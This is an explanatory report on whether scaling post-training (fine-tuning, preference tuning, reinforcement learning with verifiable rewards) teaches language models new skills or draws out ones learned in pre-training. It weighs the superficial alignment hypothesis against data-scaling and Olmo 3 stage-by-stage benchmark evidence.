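# Does scaling up post-training teach language models new skills?

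## How language models are trained, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It produces answers, essays or code by picking one token after another. Developers build the model in two broad phases. In pre-training, they fit it to an enormous body of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they shape how the base model responds, using example answers, judgements of which answer is better, and rewards for answers that pass an automatic check.

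Models get better at mathematics, coding and reasoning as developers put more data and computing power into post-training. Researchers disagree about whether post-training teaches the model new skills or makes it reliably use skills it learned in pre-training. The answer matters for safety. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources might draw out a latent capability with little data and compute, whereas the barrier to teaching a model a new capability is higher and more predictable.

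### One problem through every stage

A single word problem can illustrate what each stage of training contributes. The Hugging Face page for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, gives this sample problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, so how many did she sell in the two months? The worked solution halves 48 to get 24, then adds 24 to 48 to get 72.

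Pre-training runs the model over a document, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token likelier. Nothing marks Natalia's problem as a problem or 72 as its answer. If a homework page containing the problem is in the data, the model becomes slightly more likely to predict "72" after "48 + 24 =". A page with a wrong sum would make the wrong number more likely by just as much. But arithmetic, English and the usual layout of a worked solution all help with prediction across a very large number of pages, so the model learns a good deal of each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage in the making of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports pre-training on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens.

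Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different data. The Olmo 3 team used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, so a model at this stage sees far more problems like Natalia's, with the steps written out. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) finds no standard definition and defines mid-training as an intermediate phase that is longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pre-training, with data more specialised than general web text. This report treats mid-training as a late part of pre-training and calls the resulting model the base model.

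That convention matters because mid-training can include practice at skills that are later credited to post-training. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, put instruction data and "thinking traces" (long written-out reasoning) into the mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training. If such a base model can already solve Natalia's problem, that result reflects the mid-training mix as well as raw text.

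Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. The developer supplies a prompt and an example response, and training raises the probability of that response, token by token. For Natalia's problem, the model trains on the whole worked solution, which halves, then adds, then states the total in a particular format. A person or a stronger model may write the solution; using a stronger model is called distillation. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post on the release, the recipes for the family's two main post-trained versions distil from a variety of leading models. The loss function is the same whoever wrote the examples, so what SFT can teach depends on what the examples contain.

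Preference tuning uses a weaker signal. An annotator, human or machine, marks the better of two solutions to Natalia's problem, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. The classic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to such judgements, then trains the language model to score well with it. The Olmo 3 team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs themselves. In both methods, the signal ranks two responses but doesn't include the correct answer, so a fluent solution that ends in the wrong answer, 62, can beat a curt one that ends in the right answer, 72, if the annotator is careless or has other priorities.

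The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), supplies no solution at all. The model writes its own attempts and a program checks whether each one ends in 72. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, for a procedure that takes the RLHF objective and puts a verification function in place of the reward model: a fixed reward if the answer checks as correct, zero otherwise. For code, the check is usually a suite of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximises as

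$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is an attempt, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs.

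A widely used algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same problem and scores each against the rest of the group. If every attempt at Natalia's problem fails, they all score the same, and the model has nothing to learn from. So this form of RLVR can make the correct answer, 72, more frequent only if the model already reaches it at least occasionally. This requirement is central to much of the later argument.

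Post-training is still the shorter phase in the Olmo 3 project. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Pre-training, including mid-training and an extension to longer documents, took roughly 47 of those days, and post-training took roughly 9. The team nonetheless reports gains at each of the three post-training stages.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

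The sceptical view of post-training got its name in May 2023, before the term RLVR existed, when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis (SAH). The hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (the paper's word for post-training) "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. In other words, the base model can already write in many registers, including that of a helpful expert, and post-training selects one. *LIMA* concludes that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pre-trained model "sufficiently".

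To test it, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples to produce LIMA. Four hundred examples came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves, in a uniform tone. They used no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They then gave 300 prompts to LIMA and five other models, and asked crowd workers which of two responses was better, or whether neither was.

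The workers rated LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a side experiment, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on up to sixteen times more data from one source did not raise the grades, but more varied prompts and better answers did. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share of "excellent" conversational turns from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the model already had the ability to converse.

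These results were striking for 2023 and help explain why the hypothesis caught on, but they measured whether people liked a response. The forum critique *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* mostly concerns harmful and dishonest answers, but it also criticizes Zhou and colleagues for running no benchmark tests and not defining "sufficiently".

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) later showed that a judge can strongly prefer the responses of a less accurate model. The paper compared two copies of Llama-3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of the GSM8K test correctly and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to those same problems, using the judging prompt from LIMA, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the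 GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. A preference study of this kind can support a claim about style, but it doesn't measure whether a model's mathematics is correct.

### Three claims under one name

Raghavendra and colleagues also split the SAH into three claims, which people on both sides often run together:

- a model's knowledge comes entirely from pre-training;
- post-training is about style and teaches no new capability;
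- a small number of examples saturates performance on a task, so that further examples add nothing.

The list makes somewhat stronger claims than the original. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", which allows for a model learning a few facts late, and a model can be tuned "sufficiently" before its performance saturates. Separating the claims is still useful because each needs different evidence. One can test the claim about knowledge by fine-tuning a model on events that postdate its pre-training data and checking whether it can use that information. Scaling is relevant to the other two claims, and most of the confusion is about them.

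Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of word problems before fine-tuning, 45% after 1,000 examples and 60% after 7,000. (The numbers are invented.) The saturation claim is then false for that task, because examples after the first thousand still helped. The claim about capability could still be true. Perhaps the base model could already halve 48 and add the result, but misread the question or dropped a digit in most attempts, and needed thousands of examples to stop making these mistakes. To conclude from the rising accuracy that the model acquired a new capability, one must also assume that making an existing ability reliable takes only a few examples.

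Some critics of the SAH read it that way. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, observe that Raghavendra and colleagues, among others, assume that a model which already has the capability for a task should saturate on it very easily. LIMA's corollary encourages this reading because it is based on the same inference, that a few examples are enough if the capability is already there. But that inference is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence. Donoway and colleagues state explicitly that accuracy can improve with more data whether training draws out an existing capability or teaches a new one. They add that both cases can start from the same score, because a model's answers before training may look the same whether the capability is latent or absent.

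Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute the confusion to the wording of the SAH, which leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined, so its supporters have argued for it in different ways. Only some argue from the amount of data, by showing that a few examples are enough to adapt a model. Others show that changing a small fraction of the model's parameters is enough, or that a well-designed prompt is enough without any training.

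### Elicitation, teaching and repeated attempts

The disagreement is clearer if we separate elicitation from teaching. Elicitation means getting a model to do reliably what the base model could already do within a practical budget of attempts and computation. Teaching means giving the model an ability that the base model could not practically reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls this capability creation. Both definitions need a practical limit because a language model gives nearly every string of text at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle produce almost anything.

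Donoway and colleagues give a simple example of elicitation. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several defensible answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can already give any of them needs perhaps one example to learn which kind the user wants. Its score may then rise sharply even though its arithmetic has not improved. According to their analysis, models generally learn format early because there is little of it to learn, while learning a missing capability takes more data.

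A base model that usually fails a problem may still solve it occasionally, so researchers test what the model can already do by letting it try many times. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving Natalia's problem on any one attempt. The chance that 128 independent attempts all fail is $0.98^{128}$, or about 0.075, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. In general, a model with success rate $p$ has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of solving the problem at least once in $k$ independent attempts.

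This arithmetic applies to a single problem, not to a benchmark average. A model with a pass@1 of 2% on a hundred problems might have a 2% chance on each of them, or it might always solve two and never the other 98. Its pass@128 would be about 92% in the first case and 2% in the second. Pass@k measures a model's coverage, the set of problems it solves at least once within k attempts, which pass@1 doesn't show. When answers are numerical, though, an attempt can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still count.

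The measure predates the present dispute. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used it, under the name "test@N", in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the same problems for up to 100 passes. Its score on a single attempt kept rising more or less steadily, but its score over 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, which narrowed the range of solutions the model produced. Training can therefore make a model more reliable on a single attempt but less capable over many, so a single score can't measure both.

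### The benchmarks and the three positions

Five benchmarks recur in the evidence. Ettinger and colleagues give percentage scores on four of them for Olmo 2 Instruct and the later Olmo 3.1 Think, both with 32 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Olmo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps | not listed | not listed |
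| MATH | competition problems, a larger and much harder set than GSM8K | 49.2 | 96.2 |
| AIME | a yearly American contest for strong school students, with whole-number answers (2025 edition scored here) | 0.9 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems collected over time from contest sites, which tests check (version 3) | 10.6 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 85.8 | 93.8 |

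The AIME score rises from almost zero to more than 75% between the two models. The table can't show how much of that gain comes from post-training, because the models also differ in their pre-training and mid-training data.

Raghavendra and colleagues take the teaching position. They argue that post-training improves a model's reasoning as well as its style, and continues to do so as the amount of data grows, so the SAH is at best an over-simplification. Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a more precise version of the elicitation position, in which pre-training supplies most of what a task requires and adapting the model to the task often takes only a few kilobytes of added information. Li and Liu hold that the answer depends on whether the base model could practically reach the behaviour beforehand, whatever the training method is called.

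## The case for teaching: results keep improving as fine-tuning data grow

In mathematics and programming, researchers have repeatedly found that models keep improving as fine-tuning data grow from a few hundred examples to a hundred thousand, and in some cases to more than a million. People who hold the teaching position conclude that the later examples must convey more than style. If post-training only set a style, a model would stop improving once it had learned the style, and a few hundred examples should be enough for that. For word problems, the style is something like "write out the steps, then put the answer where the reader expects it".

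It is well established that results keep improving as fine-tuning data grow. How strongly this suggests that models are learning new skills depends on what the added examples contain and which problems the model starts to get right.

### Accuracy as a function of training examples

Raghavendra and colleagues made the argument directly in 2024. They took base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families and fine-tuned them on sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping where a dataset ran out. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, questions that take two steps of factual recall, coding, and following instructions. They fitted the results to a power law,

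$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the percentage score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. Doubling the data therefore multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.095, which would take a model from 40% to about 44%. The fitted curve runs through roughly 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at the full 7,500. Coding improved far more slowly. There $b$ is 23.43 for the same model, so a doubling raises the score by only about 3% of its value.

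They then looked at which mistakes went away. Their training response to Natalia's problem is laid out as two questions with answers, first how many clips she sold in May and then the total, followed by a marker and the final answer, 72. A model can learn this layout and still double 48 where it should halve it. They used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers into errors of format, reasoning and arithmetic. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This fits the earlier comparison, in which a copy trained on LIMA's chat examples was far less accurate on GSM8K than one trained on as many GSM8K problems. To check that leaked test problems didn't explain the improvement, they also tested the GSM8K-trained models on GSM1k, an unpublished set of similar problems, and saw a similar trend.

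The error analysis is weaker than it looks. In mathematics, the number of reasoning errors correlates with the total number of mistakes with an $r^2$ of 0.98, but the figure for format errors is also high, at 0.93, and each comes from only four versions of one model. Wrong answers usually contain a reasoning error, so reasoning errors and total mistakes would rise and fall together whatever training did. The power law also has no ceiling. When extrapolated, the curve for Llama-3 8B passes 100% at around 280,000 examples, so it can only describe the range that the experiment covered.

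The same table of constants also gives some support to the view that fine-tuning elicits skills the model already has. With all 7,500 examples, the fitted curves give about 62% for Llama-3 8B and about 22% for Llama-2 7B, a model of nearly the same size that went through the same fine-tuning. The curves for different base models never cross. Much of the final score therefore depends on the base model. Raghavendra and colleagues also hedge on the central point, writing that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". The second possibility is consistent with elicitation.

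### Facts from after pre-training

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the strict claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when they say Llama-3 8B's pre-training data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a question that needs one more step, such as who that artist's father is.

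Before any training on the events, the base model answered 12% of the two-step questions correctly. After fine-tuning on the events, it answered 37%. A second copy had first practised on multi-step questions that contained nothing newer than the cutoff. That copy went from 27% to 55%. So fine-tuning can put new facts into a model, and the strict claim is false, though LIMA's softer original survives. (Scores on the direct questions rose further, to 65% and 81%, but the models had trained on those very questions.)

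A variant of the experiment is more relevant to the dispute about skills, because it put the relevant event into the prompt, so neither model had to remember it, only use it. The base model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly, and the copy trained on multi-step questions answered 71%. Generic chat training closed part of that gap, since a copy fine-tuned on the LIMA examples reached 48%, but the other 23 points required training on multi-step questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 100 questions.

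### From thousands of examples to millions

Writing a million worked solutions by hand is impractical, so the larger studies use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model is trained on solutions generated by a strong "teacher" model.

In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA built a set of 14 million problem-solution pairs. The teacher model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, Meta's largest of that generation, wrote many solutions to the training problems of MATH and GSM8K, then created similar problems, for a total of about 600,000 distinct problems. The new problems had no known answers, so the team took the most common answer among 32 attempts as correct. They also removed about 50,000 generated problems that looked like paraphrases of test problems.

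Toshniwal and colleagues trained the student model, the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, on subsets of 1, 2 and 5 million pairs and on the full set of 14 million. With 1 million pairs, it already scored higher on MATH than Meta's own post-trained version of the same model (51.9%) and a rival open model (55.2%). With all 14 million it reached 67.8%, and the team saw no sign that the gains were running out. Since the score at 1 million was already above 55.2%, the other 13 million pairs added less than 13 points, which is still a large gain for a model that had already seen a million worked solutions.

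The results on other tests are less consistent. On AIME 2024, the fully trained student solved 3 of 30 problems, while Meta's version solved 2. A 70-billion-parameter student, trained on 5 million pairs, beat its Meta counterpart on MATH by about 4 points but did slightly worse on GSM8K and AIME. The team suspects the recipe suited weaker models, since they had tuned every choice on the 8B model.

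A larger dataset usually means more training steps, so the gains in all such curves might come from the extra optimisation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) largely address this concern in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of mathematics and code, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They trained on each dataset until accuracy stopped rising, which took five or six passes for the two largest, where they report progress pass by pass. The larger of these two still gave a better model, even though more passes over the smaller one had stopped helping.

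Some small additions of data still produced visible gains. Adding 16,000 mathematics examples to the third dataset raised the AIME 2024 score by 4 points and the AIME 2025 score by 2. The last expansion, which kept roughly the same problems and added more solutions to each, raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.3% to 49.3%. Liu and colleagues removed any training problem that shared nine consecutive words with a test problem, and they note that the 2025 contest carries less risk of contamination than earlier ones.

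Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful numbers in *OpenThoughts*, because they report results on several benchmarks of different difficulty. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose problems and solutions, then assembled 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student had already been through post-training, so the first row below is not a base model's score.

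| Training examples | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (May 2023 to May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.6 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| 12,000 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 90.0 | 69.0 | 64.5 |

MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. The 12,000-example row comes from a separate experiment whose student model Guha and colleagues don't name, so it may not be exactly comparable with the other rows. They also report dips and jumps in their curves that retraining and retesting on the same data did not fully explain. AIME has only 30 problems, though they averaged scores over ten runs.

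The gains aren't specific to Qwen models. Fine-tuning on the same 100,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH500.

Results also depend on how the data are made. An earlier release from the project, with 114,000 examples, gave a 7B model that scored 29.3% on AIME 2024. The newer recipe beat that score with 12,000 examples and far exceeded it with 100,000. A scaling curve applies to one way of making data, and a better way raises the whole curve.

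### New problems or more solutions

The case for teaching would be stronger if the gains came from new problems, because a new problem can require a method the model hasn't seen, while a fifth solution to Natalia's problem mostly gives it more practice at halving and adding. The evidence on whether new problems drive the gains is mixed.

Toshniwal and colleagues held the dataset at 256,000 pairs and varied how many distinct problems it covered. Going from 1,000 problems to 6,500 raised accuracy on MATH by 10.5 points, with the total amount of training text about the same. Liu and colleagues fitted the average score $z$ across their seven datasets to

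$$z = a \log_2 x + b \log_2 y + c$$

where $x$ is the number of distinct problems and $y$ is the number of solutions per problem. They got $a = 4.831$ and $b = 2.635$, and concluded that new problems probably count for more. These are not points gained per doubling, because the team rescaled both quantities to a common spread before fitting. The fit also has three constants and seven data points, and the first four datasets had one solution per problem, so it can only weakly separate the two effects. Their practical advice seems right all the same: add new problems while you can find them, and more solutions after that.

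Guha and colleagues, however, found that a training set of 31,600 examples worked about as well with sixteen solutions to each of roughly 2,000 problems as with one solution to each of 31,600 problems. They concluded that variety in problems may matter little once the answers vary enough. Drawing problems from many sources even lowered scores. Training on code problems from the best two sources gave an average of 41.3% across all benchmarks, while training on code problems from sixteen sources gave 36.4%.

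These results may conflict less than they seem to. In the 1,000-problem condition, Toshniwal and colleagues used about 256 solutions per problem, and the 200th solution surely adds less than the tenth. Their solutions were also only a couple of hundred tokens long, while those in OpenThoughts averaged over 11,000 tokens and contained false starts, checks and second approaches. One such solution may contain as much variety as several short ones. But if training on 2,000 problems can work as well as training on 31,600, then a good part of the gain must come from something other than new kinds of problem.

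### What the solutions contribute

Toshniwal and colleagues ran a cleaner test for teaching by comparing a strong teacher's solutions with the student's own. They had the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, and the teacher, the 405B model, solve the same training problems, kept only solutions that reached the right answer, and matched the number of solutions for every problem. The student scored 30.1% on MATH after training on its own solutions and 37.9% after training on the teacher's. The two datasets had the same problems, answers and size, so the extra 7.8 points came from how the teacher solved the problems.

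The team's preliminary explanation is that the small model more often reaches a right answer by bad reasoning. Their next finding is hard to reconcile with this. They spoiled part of the training data, either by using solutions that ended in a wrong answer or by attaching correct solutions to unrelated problems. With at least 256,000 examples, spoiling up to 20% of the data did little or no harm, and performance stayed strong even with 40% of the solutions attached to the wrong problems. Guha and colleagues likewise found that filtering out doubtful answers gave no meaningful benefit. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) found that keeping only code that passed its tests lowered accuracy, so they gave priority to varied problems over correct solutions.

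If a student learned specific methods from specific solutions, we would expect wrong solutions to do more damage than they do. Proponents of elicitation can argue that the student is mostly learning a way of working, which a solution can still demonstrate when its final line is wrong. Those who favor the teaching account can reply that errors scattered over hundreds of thousands of examples largely cancel out, as they would in any statistical fit. Neither study rules out the other reading.

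A model with lower scores can be the better teacher. Guha and colleagues trained better students with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance exam.

It is unclear whether long reasoning counts as style. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 long solutions and cut the passages where the teacher model stops to reconsider, which shrank the average solution from 11,593 tokens to 328. A model trained on the shortened solutions scored 5.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.0% for one trained on the uncut versions. They also tested a Llama-based reasoning model from NVIDIA whose long reasoning users can switch on or off in the prompt. Using the same parameters, it scored 61.3% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 4.0% with it off.

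So a change in how a model answers can raise its score on a hard benchmark by more than fifty points. If "style" includes working at length and checking along the way, the simplest version of the teaching argument looks wrong to assume that style is too shallow to move a mathematics score this much. But it would be a stretch to call this way of working a format in LIMA's sense, because knowing when to doubt a step and what to try next is a large part of what people mean by being good at mathematics. The two camps could agree on every number here and still disagree about whether to call the improvement style or skill.

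### Preference data

All of these curves plot results against the number of example responses. Raghavendra and colleagues studied only SFT and left open how gains grow with human feedback, and the distillation projects varied only problems and solutions. Their results don't automatically carry over to preference tuning, where the benefit of adding preference pairs depends on what the judge notices.

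In the comparison with LIMA's data, GPT-4o strongly preferred the chat-trained model's responses on mathematics, even though that model was much worse at mathematics. On the two-step factual questions, it chose the task-trained model's response 57% of the time and the chat-trained model's 20% of the time, and the task-trained model was in fact more accurate, at 36% against 21%. A preference dataset built from GPT-4o's judgements would probably stop helping with mathematics early, once the student had learned the style GPT-4o preferred, but it might help for longer with the factual questions. This is a guess from a judging experiment, since Raghavendra and colleagues didn't train a model on those judgements.

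### Early gains and late gains

Sceptics such as Nathan Lambert of the Interconnects newsletter reply that a small amount of data produces most of the improvement. Whether that is true depends on whether one measures the gain per example or per doubling of the data. On the fitted GSM8K curve for Llama-3 8B, the first 100 examples bring the model to about 36% and the remaining 7,400 add about 27 points, so the early examples add far more each. But doubling the data from 100 to 200 examples adds about 3.4 points, while doubling it from 3,750 to 7,500 adds about 5.4. A curve like this has no bend that marks where elicitation ends and teaching begins.

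How long results keep improving also depends on the benchmark. In the OpenThoughts table, MATH500 plateaus early, as the sceptics describe, gaining 13.4 points from the first 12,000 examples and 1.0 from the final twelvefold increase. AIME 2024 gains 19.0 points at first, then 20.3, then 14.7. LiveCodeBench gains 20.8 points from the last increase, more than from all the earlier ones combined, though the unexplained jumps in these curves are a reason not to rely heavily on a single interval. Guha and colleagues report that MATH500 and another contest benchmark were saturating at the largest data size while many others were still rising. The early plateau in mathematics seems largely due to tests that the student model soon nearly masters.

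That is a good answer to the claim that a few examples saturate performance, but a weaker answer to the claim about capability, because hard problems would also show late gains if training only made the model more dependable. Suppose a solution needs $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others, so it solves the problem with probability $q^n$. Raising $q$ from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the success rate on a two-step problem from 81% to 90%, and on a twenty-step problem from 12% to 36%. Raising it further to 0.99 adds 8 percentage points on the two-step problem and 46 on the twenty-step one. Scores on the easy benchmark therefore level off early while scores on the hard one keep rising, even though the model hasn't learned any step it couldn't do before.

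The steps in a real solution aren't independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. Still, to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model new skills or only made it more reliable, we need to know whether it could sometimes solve the newly solved problems before. For distilled models, that means giving the student many attempts at the same problems before fine-tuning.

Some results also suggest where this kind of scaling slows down. Ahmad and colleagues reached 61.8% on LiveCodeBench with SFT alone, ahead of competing models trained with reinforcement learning. The follow-up, *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025), expanded the data to about 1.4 million Python examples and 1.17 million in C++. Smaller students gained the most. The 32-billion-parameter student also improved, but its gains suggested that it might be nearing the limit of what more solutions to "existing problem types"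 could add. Raghavendra and colleagues had instead found that larger models gained more from extra data, but they used thousands of examples and older models with much more room to improve.

The strongest challenge to the teaching view comes from Liu and colleagues, who then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to students trained on two of their datasets. The student with more distilled data led by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before RLVR and by 1.6 points after it. RLVR supplies no solutions, so the student with less data closed most of the gap without seeing the solutions it had missed, and the extra examples had mainly given the other student a head start. However, both students had already trained on a lot of distilled data, and this is one benchmark of 30 problems, on which the stronger student's progress was already levelling off.

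## The case for teaching: large post-training pipelines and reinforcement learning compute

Besides fine-tuning data, developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, which has grown from a brief last step into a stage that can use as much compute as the whole training of a smaller model. Scores keep rising as developers add more reinforcement learning, which gives the teaching position a second argument of the same kind.

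A new release usually combines a new base model, new mid-training data and a new post-training recipe, so readers can't tell from its higher score which of these caused the improvement.

### From a thousand examples to a major training stage

LIMA's post-training in 2023 was a single round of SFT on 1,000 examples. By late 2024, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe, developed on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, had three stages: SFT, DPO and RLVR. The institute then applied the recipe to its own base models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that all three stages carried over easily.

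In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by skipping SFT and applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that this took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) That percentage is roughly consistent with the $5.576 million that Ettinger and colleagues quote for training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1-Zero started from. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $5.576 million buys about 2.8 million GPU-hours, and 100,000 is 3.6% of that.

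Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. These ratios don't give reinforcement learning's share of total compute. A tenfold rise could end at 10% of pre-training compute or at 50%, depending on whether it started at 1% or 5%. The ratios also don't show what the extra compute achieved, because successive models can differ in many other ways.

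### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 allows a much closer look, because its developers published the data and the intermediate models for every stage. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, later added the computing time for each. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Training data | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | 1,050,287 |
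| Mid-training | two runs of 100 billion tokens each | 29,058 |
| Extension to long documents | 100 billion tokens | 23,497 |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | 18,070 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs of responses | 661 |
| RLVR | about 105,000 prompts | 95,900 |

Mid-training raised mathematics scores substantially before post-training began. Ettinger and colleagues average scores on GSM8K, a variant of it and MATH. The 32B model's average rose from 48.4 after pre-training to 69.7 after mid-training, and the 7B model's rose from 23.5 to 59.8. In both models, mid-training used less than 4% as many tokens as pre-training. Extending the 32B model to long documents then lowered its average by about 8 points.

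The team then used SFT to train the model on long reasoning traces from two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After SFT, the model scored 95.6 on MATH, compared with 42.9 for the finished base model. The team used separate test suites for base and post-trained models and allowed the post-trained models up to 32,768 tokens per answer, so part of the gap comes from being able to reason at length.

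An experiment on the SFT data gives evidence for both sides. Starting from an internal OLMo 2 checkpoint, the team fine-tuned on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the run with up to 100,000 further examples from one source at a time. Adding one set of instruction-following examples raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4, while MATH stayed at about 74.5. We would expect such specific gains if post-training teaches new skills. But the same examples also raised MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from 52.4 to 64.1. Practice at following instructions is very unlikely to have taught the model enough about subjects like law and chemistry to explain that gain. More likely, the model already knew the answers and got better at giving them in the way the test required.

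By the DPO stage, further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, another strong reasoning model, made the Olmo model worse. The team instead paired each of these responses with a response from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the better one, which raised its scores. Ettinger and colleagues say that this expands the model's "reasoning frontier" beyond what SFT can provide. Copying the good responses had stopped helping, so the useful signal must have been the contrast with the bad ones. The model may have learned to reason in new ways, or it may have dropped bad habits that had been spoiling reasoning it could already do.

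The last stage was reinforcement learning. Its prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and another language model judged the chat responses. The team removed the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which allows larger changes. They also discarded any group of attempts that all earned the same reward. A model this strong would presumably solve Natalia's problem on every attempt, so that problem would drop out of training. The first release, Olmo 3 Think, was trained for 750 reinforcement learning steps. The team then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

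| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 RLVR steps | After 2,300 RLVR steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (harder instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
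| AlpacaEval (chat, judged by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

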